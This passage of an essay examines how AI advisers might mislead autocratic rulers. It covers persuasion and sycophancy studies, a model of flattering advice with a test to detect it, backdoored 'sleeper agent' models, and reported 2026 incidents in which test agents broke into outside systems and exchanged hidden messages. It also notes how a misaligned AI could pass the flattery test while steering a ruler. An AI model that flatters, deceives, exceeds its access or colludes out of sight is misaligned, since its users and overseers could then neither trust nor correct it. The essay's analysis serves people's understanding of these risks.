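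*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with people who persuade others for a living or in competition. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A ruler's AI adviser would have access to his government's files, which would give it far more facts to cite than any system in these studies had, and he would have little time to check them.

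### Advice that follows the ruler's wishes

An AI adviser may also mislead a ruler by telling him what he wants to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants would, for example, abandon a correct answer when the user questioned it. This happens partly because developers train these systems on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

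Flattery also makes an adviser more convincing. Of the strategies Jones and colleagues identified in their conversations, flattery was the most closely associated with success.

An informal test suggests that AI chatbots can become more willing to give political advice as they learn about a user, without the advice fitting that user. For *Even the Chatbot Sucks Up to Me for a Vote* (2026), an article in Hebrew on the Israeli news site Ynet, a journalist asked four leading chatbots which party to vote for. They named a party in 3 of 40 conversations in new accounts, compared with 28 of 40 in accounts that held a real user's history. Several guesses were far off, such as a right-wing party for a man who votes for the left.

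*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) analyses a form of flattery that does not depend on the AI seeking power. The AI knows more than the person it advises about a fact that affects him. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off he seems to be, so it biases its advice towards what he would like to believe.

An example much simpler than their model shows the effect. Let *t* be the true chance that an invasion will succeed, *d* the chance the ruler would like to hear, and *w* the weight the AI gives to pleasing him. Its answer is

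(1 − *w*)*t* + *wd*.

If the true chance is 30 percent and the ruler hopes for 90, the AI tells him 60 percent when *w* is 0.5. A ruler who doesn't suspect flattery believes that figure, but one who knows how the AI behaves can work back from 60 to 30. Egorov and Sonin describe this as filtering out the predictable part of the distortion.

Even this ruler learns less than he would from an honest adviser, because the adviser's answers change less than the facts do. If the true chance rose from 30 to 50 percent, the answer would rise only from 60 to 70. Advice can also come in words, which he can convert to a figure only roughly. If he can estimate the answer only to within 5 points, he can estimate the true chance only to within 10.

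In Egorov and Sonin's model, better-informed people receive more informative, less slanted advice, probably because the AI gains little by flattering someone whose beliefs it can hardly change. In the example, being better informed would lower *w*. If *w* fell to 0.2, the AI would tell the ruler 42 percent instead of 60. Sophistication, meaning the ability to see through flattery, helps less reliably because it improves how a person interprets the advice but can make the advice itself worse.

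A paranoid ruler may be very good at seeing through flattery and still be badly informed, because he has removed the people who would bring him information. Egorov and Sonin's results suggest that knowing the subject under discussion would protect him better than knowing that advisers flatter.

Their model also implies that the distortion does more harm to people whose beliefs differ from their wishes than to people who already believe what they want to believe, contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber. A dictator who wants a war but privately doubts his army would be more exposed than one who is already sure of victory, although the second may start the war without any encouragement.

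This suggests that if a ruler wants to be safe but believes his officials are plotting a coup, a flattering AI would tell him they are loyal. Its error would be to accuse too few people, the opposite of Eusebius's. But if the ruler is pleased to hear that he was right about the traitors, the AI would flatter him by making more accusations.

Egorov and Sonin also offer a way to detect the slant, even when nobody can change or observe the underlying facts. The user varies his stated preferences and stated beliefs separately and sees how the answers change. In the simple example, only the preference matters. If the ruler's staff tell the AI that he hopes for 10 percent instead of 90, its answer falls from 60 to 20. An 80-point change in the stated hope moved the answer by 40 points, so *w* is 0.5 and the true chance must be 30 percent.

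Lee and Na accidentally ran a rough version of this test when they got opposing answers from Gemini. A single pair of answers proves little, because chatbots can also give different answers to the same question. The researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted this in an analysis that Han quotes. A ruler's staff could repeat the question fifty times under each set of stated wishes and compare the averages.

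The test detects flattery but could miss an AI that has its own aims. Suppose a misaligned AI is trying to get the ruler to invade and answers "60 percent" regardless of what he hopes to hear. Because its answers don't change with his wishes, *w* appears to be zero, and the ruler's staff conclude that the AI is honest.

### How far the experiments apply to rulers

The participants in these studies differ from dictators. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, they were psychology students with an average age of about 22, answering puzzles that most people find hard. They faced no penalty for a wrong answer, whereas a ruler has staff to check what he reads and could be killed if he makes a mistake. Participants who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were better at resisting persuasion, and some rulers enjoy that too.

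*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found that people with more power were more confident in their own judgement and took less advice. An AI adviser might therefore have more trouble changing a dictator's mind than a student's. This confidence offers no protection against advice that agrees with him, so the finding is a reason to doubt that an AI could capture him by arguing with him, but not that it could do so by flattering him.

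Holding high office doesn't appear to remove ordinary biases. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2018) tested politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and found that the politicians made the same kinds of reasoning errors as ordinary citizens, sometimes to a greater degree. For example, they were more willing than citizens to stick with a failing policy because of what they had already spent on it.

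Leaders also tend to trust their own impressions over their analysts' evidence. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged the intentions of hostile states. The agencies mostly counted weapons, while leaders relied on vivid information, especially from their own meetings with foreign leaders. An AI that has read a ruler's letters and notes can draw on these impressions and present its advice as if they confirmed it.

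No experiment has tested a ruler who has survived several coup attempts. The finding about feedback probably applies best to such a ruler, because it depends on the information people receive and not on their character. However suspicious he is, he can't learn that an adviser is wrong if nothing reveals it. The exact percentages probably don't apply to him. A man who trusts no one might at first believe a chatbot less often than the students did, and then, after a few correct forecasts, believe it more than he believes anyone around him.

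### Distrust of the supplier

A ruler who distrusts an AI adviser could be worried about the company or government that supplied it, the officials who run it or the system itself. His existing habits protect him unevenly:

| Source of the danger | What the ruler fears | What he already does about it |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company or government | Spying, slanted answers, loss of access | Bans foreign systems, censors models, builds his own |
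| Officials who run the system | Changed instructions, hidden or invented reports | Purges, rotation, rival services |
| The system itself | It pursues aims that nobody gave it | Little that he designed for this purpose |

Autocrats take the danger of foreign influence through AI seriously. In November 2023 Putin told an AI conference in Moscow that Western models often ignored Russian culture and that a foreign monopoly on such models in Russia would be unacceptable. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in chips it sold there. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

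China also controls what domestic AI systems may say. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites subversion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second.

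These measures show that autocratic governments do not treat AI as neutral, and are good evidence against the simplest version of Harari's argument. But the tests check whether a model repeats the official line on known topics. A model could pass them and still mislead the ruler about a general's loyalty or the enemy's strength. The rules apply to services for the public, so a government could keep an uncensored model for its own use, provided officials were willing to show the leader its output.

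Censorship can also lead an AI adviser to repeat a ruler's own propaganda to him. *Resnica o AI*, an article in Slovenian, describes a study from May 2026 which found that texts from Chinese state-directed media appeared 41 times as often as Chinese Wikipedia in open collections of training data. Models gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government when people asked in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, the study also found that models gave more favourable answers in the local language about governments with tighter control of the media. A dictator who questions an AI in his own language may therefore mistake his propaganda ministry's work for an independent opinion, even if a foreign company built the system.

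A system built at home may also be partly foreign. The Russian company Yandex built one of its 2025 models by further training Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This saves a great deal of money, but the ruler has to hope that the further training removes anything unwanted.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When they searched for inputs that triggered bad behaviour and trained the model against them, it sometimes became better at hiding the trigger. They had planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a model would acquire hidden aims by accident.

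Building an AI adviser at home removes the foreign supplier but doesn't reduce the risk of misalignment, since developers in every country use similar methods. A ruler who believes the danger comes from abroad may even relax once his own engineers have built the system.

### Distrust of the officials who run it

Dictators are better prepared for officials who tamper with an AI system. They have always had to worry about secretaries who rewrite orders and police chiefs who invent plots, and changing a chatbot's instructions is similar. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

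A ruler who heard of this would recognise the problem. He could put a trusted relative in charge of the system, rotate the engineers and have a second service watch them.

Besides the general weaknesses of purges and rotation, this protection has one of its own. If the AI gives bad advice, the ruler will probably first suspect that somebody tampered with it. He arrests the engineers, and if their replacements find nothing wrong, he may take this as proof that he arrested the right people. If Harris is right, Stalin reasoned this way about his secret police in 1938. In a regime that looks for traitors behind every failure, people may be slow to consider that an AI could mislead the ruler without a human culprit.

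### Distrust of the system itself

In 2026 several incidents gave rulers reason to consider whether an AI adviser could be a threat. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents which should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

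A dictator would find these reports hard to dismiss as speculation, because the agents had secret communications, accomplices and a target, which his security services watch for in human plotters. Xi Jinping had already told a Politburo session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he called for early warning and emergency response systems to keep it under control.

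Leaders can draw other conclusions from the same news. Ya Libnan's *5 takeaways from Trump's combative Time interview* (2026) reports that Trump called warnings about AI "phony threats". He said the Justice Department and the FBI were his protection if leading AI companies did "bad things". According to 24tv.ua's *Трамп радився з нейромережею Grok перед арештом Мадуро та назвав її геніальною*, when TIME asked about OpenAI agents that had interfered with federal government websites, he asked who had hacked them and said that they weren't allowed to do that. He was treating the matter as companies breaking the law, which a president already has police to deal with.

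A dictator has even more police, and could just as easily blame an AI's misbehavior on a disloyal company and punish the company. Trump's reaction shows that a leader can know about incidents of this kind and still not regard AI systems themselves as a danger. But he is an elected president with his own reasons to support the industry, so his reaction doesn't show how Xi or Putin would respond.

A ruler who takes the danger seriously will probably guard against what happened in 2026. He can cut his AI adviser off from the internet, forbid it to control other machines, keep it away from the army's communications and have guards watch the computers. These precautions resemble coup-proofing, and they are sensible against a system that might break into something.

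An AI adviser can steer a ruler through the reports he reads, and it can write those on an isolated computer in the palace without breaking into anything. Isolation might increase his confidence in it, because he would know that no foreign power could reach the machine and that no official could use it without permission. He might well show it papers that he would never show a minister.
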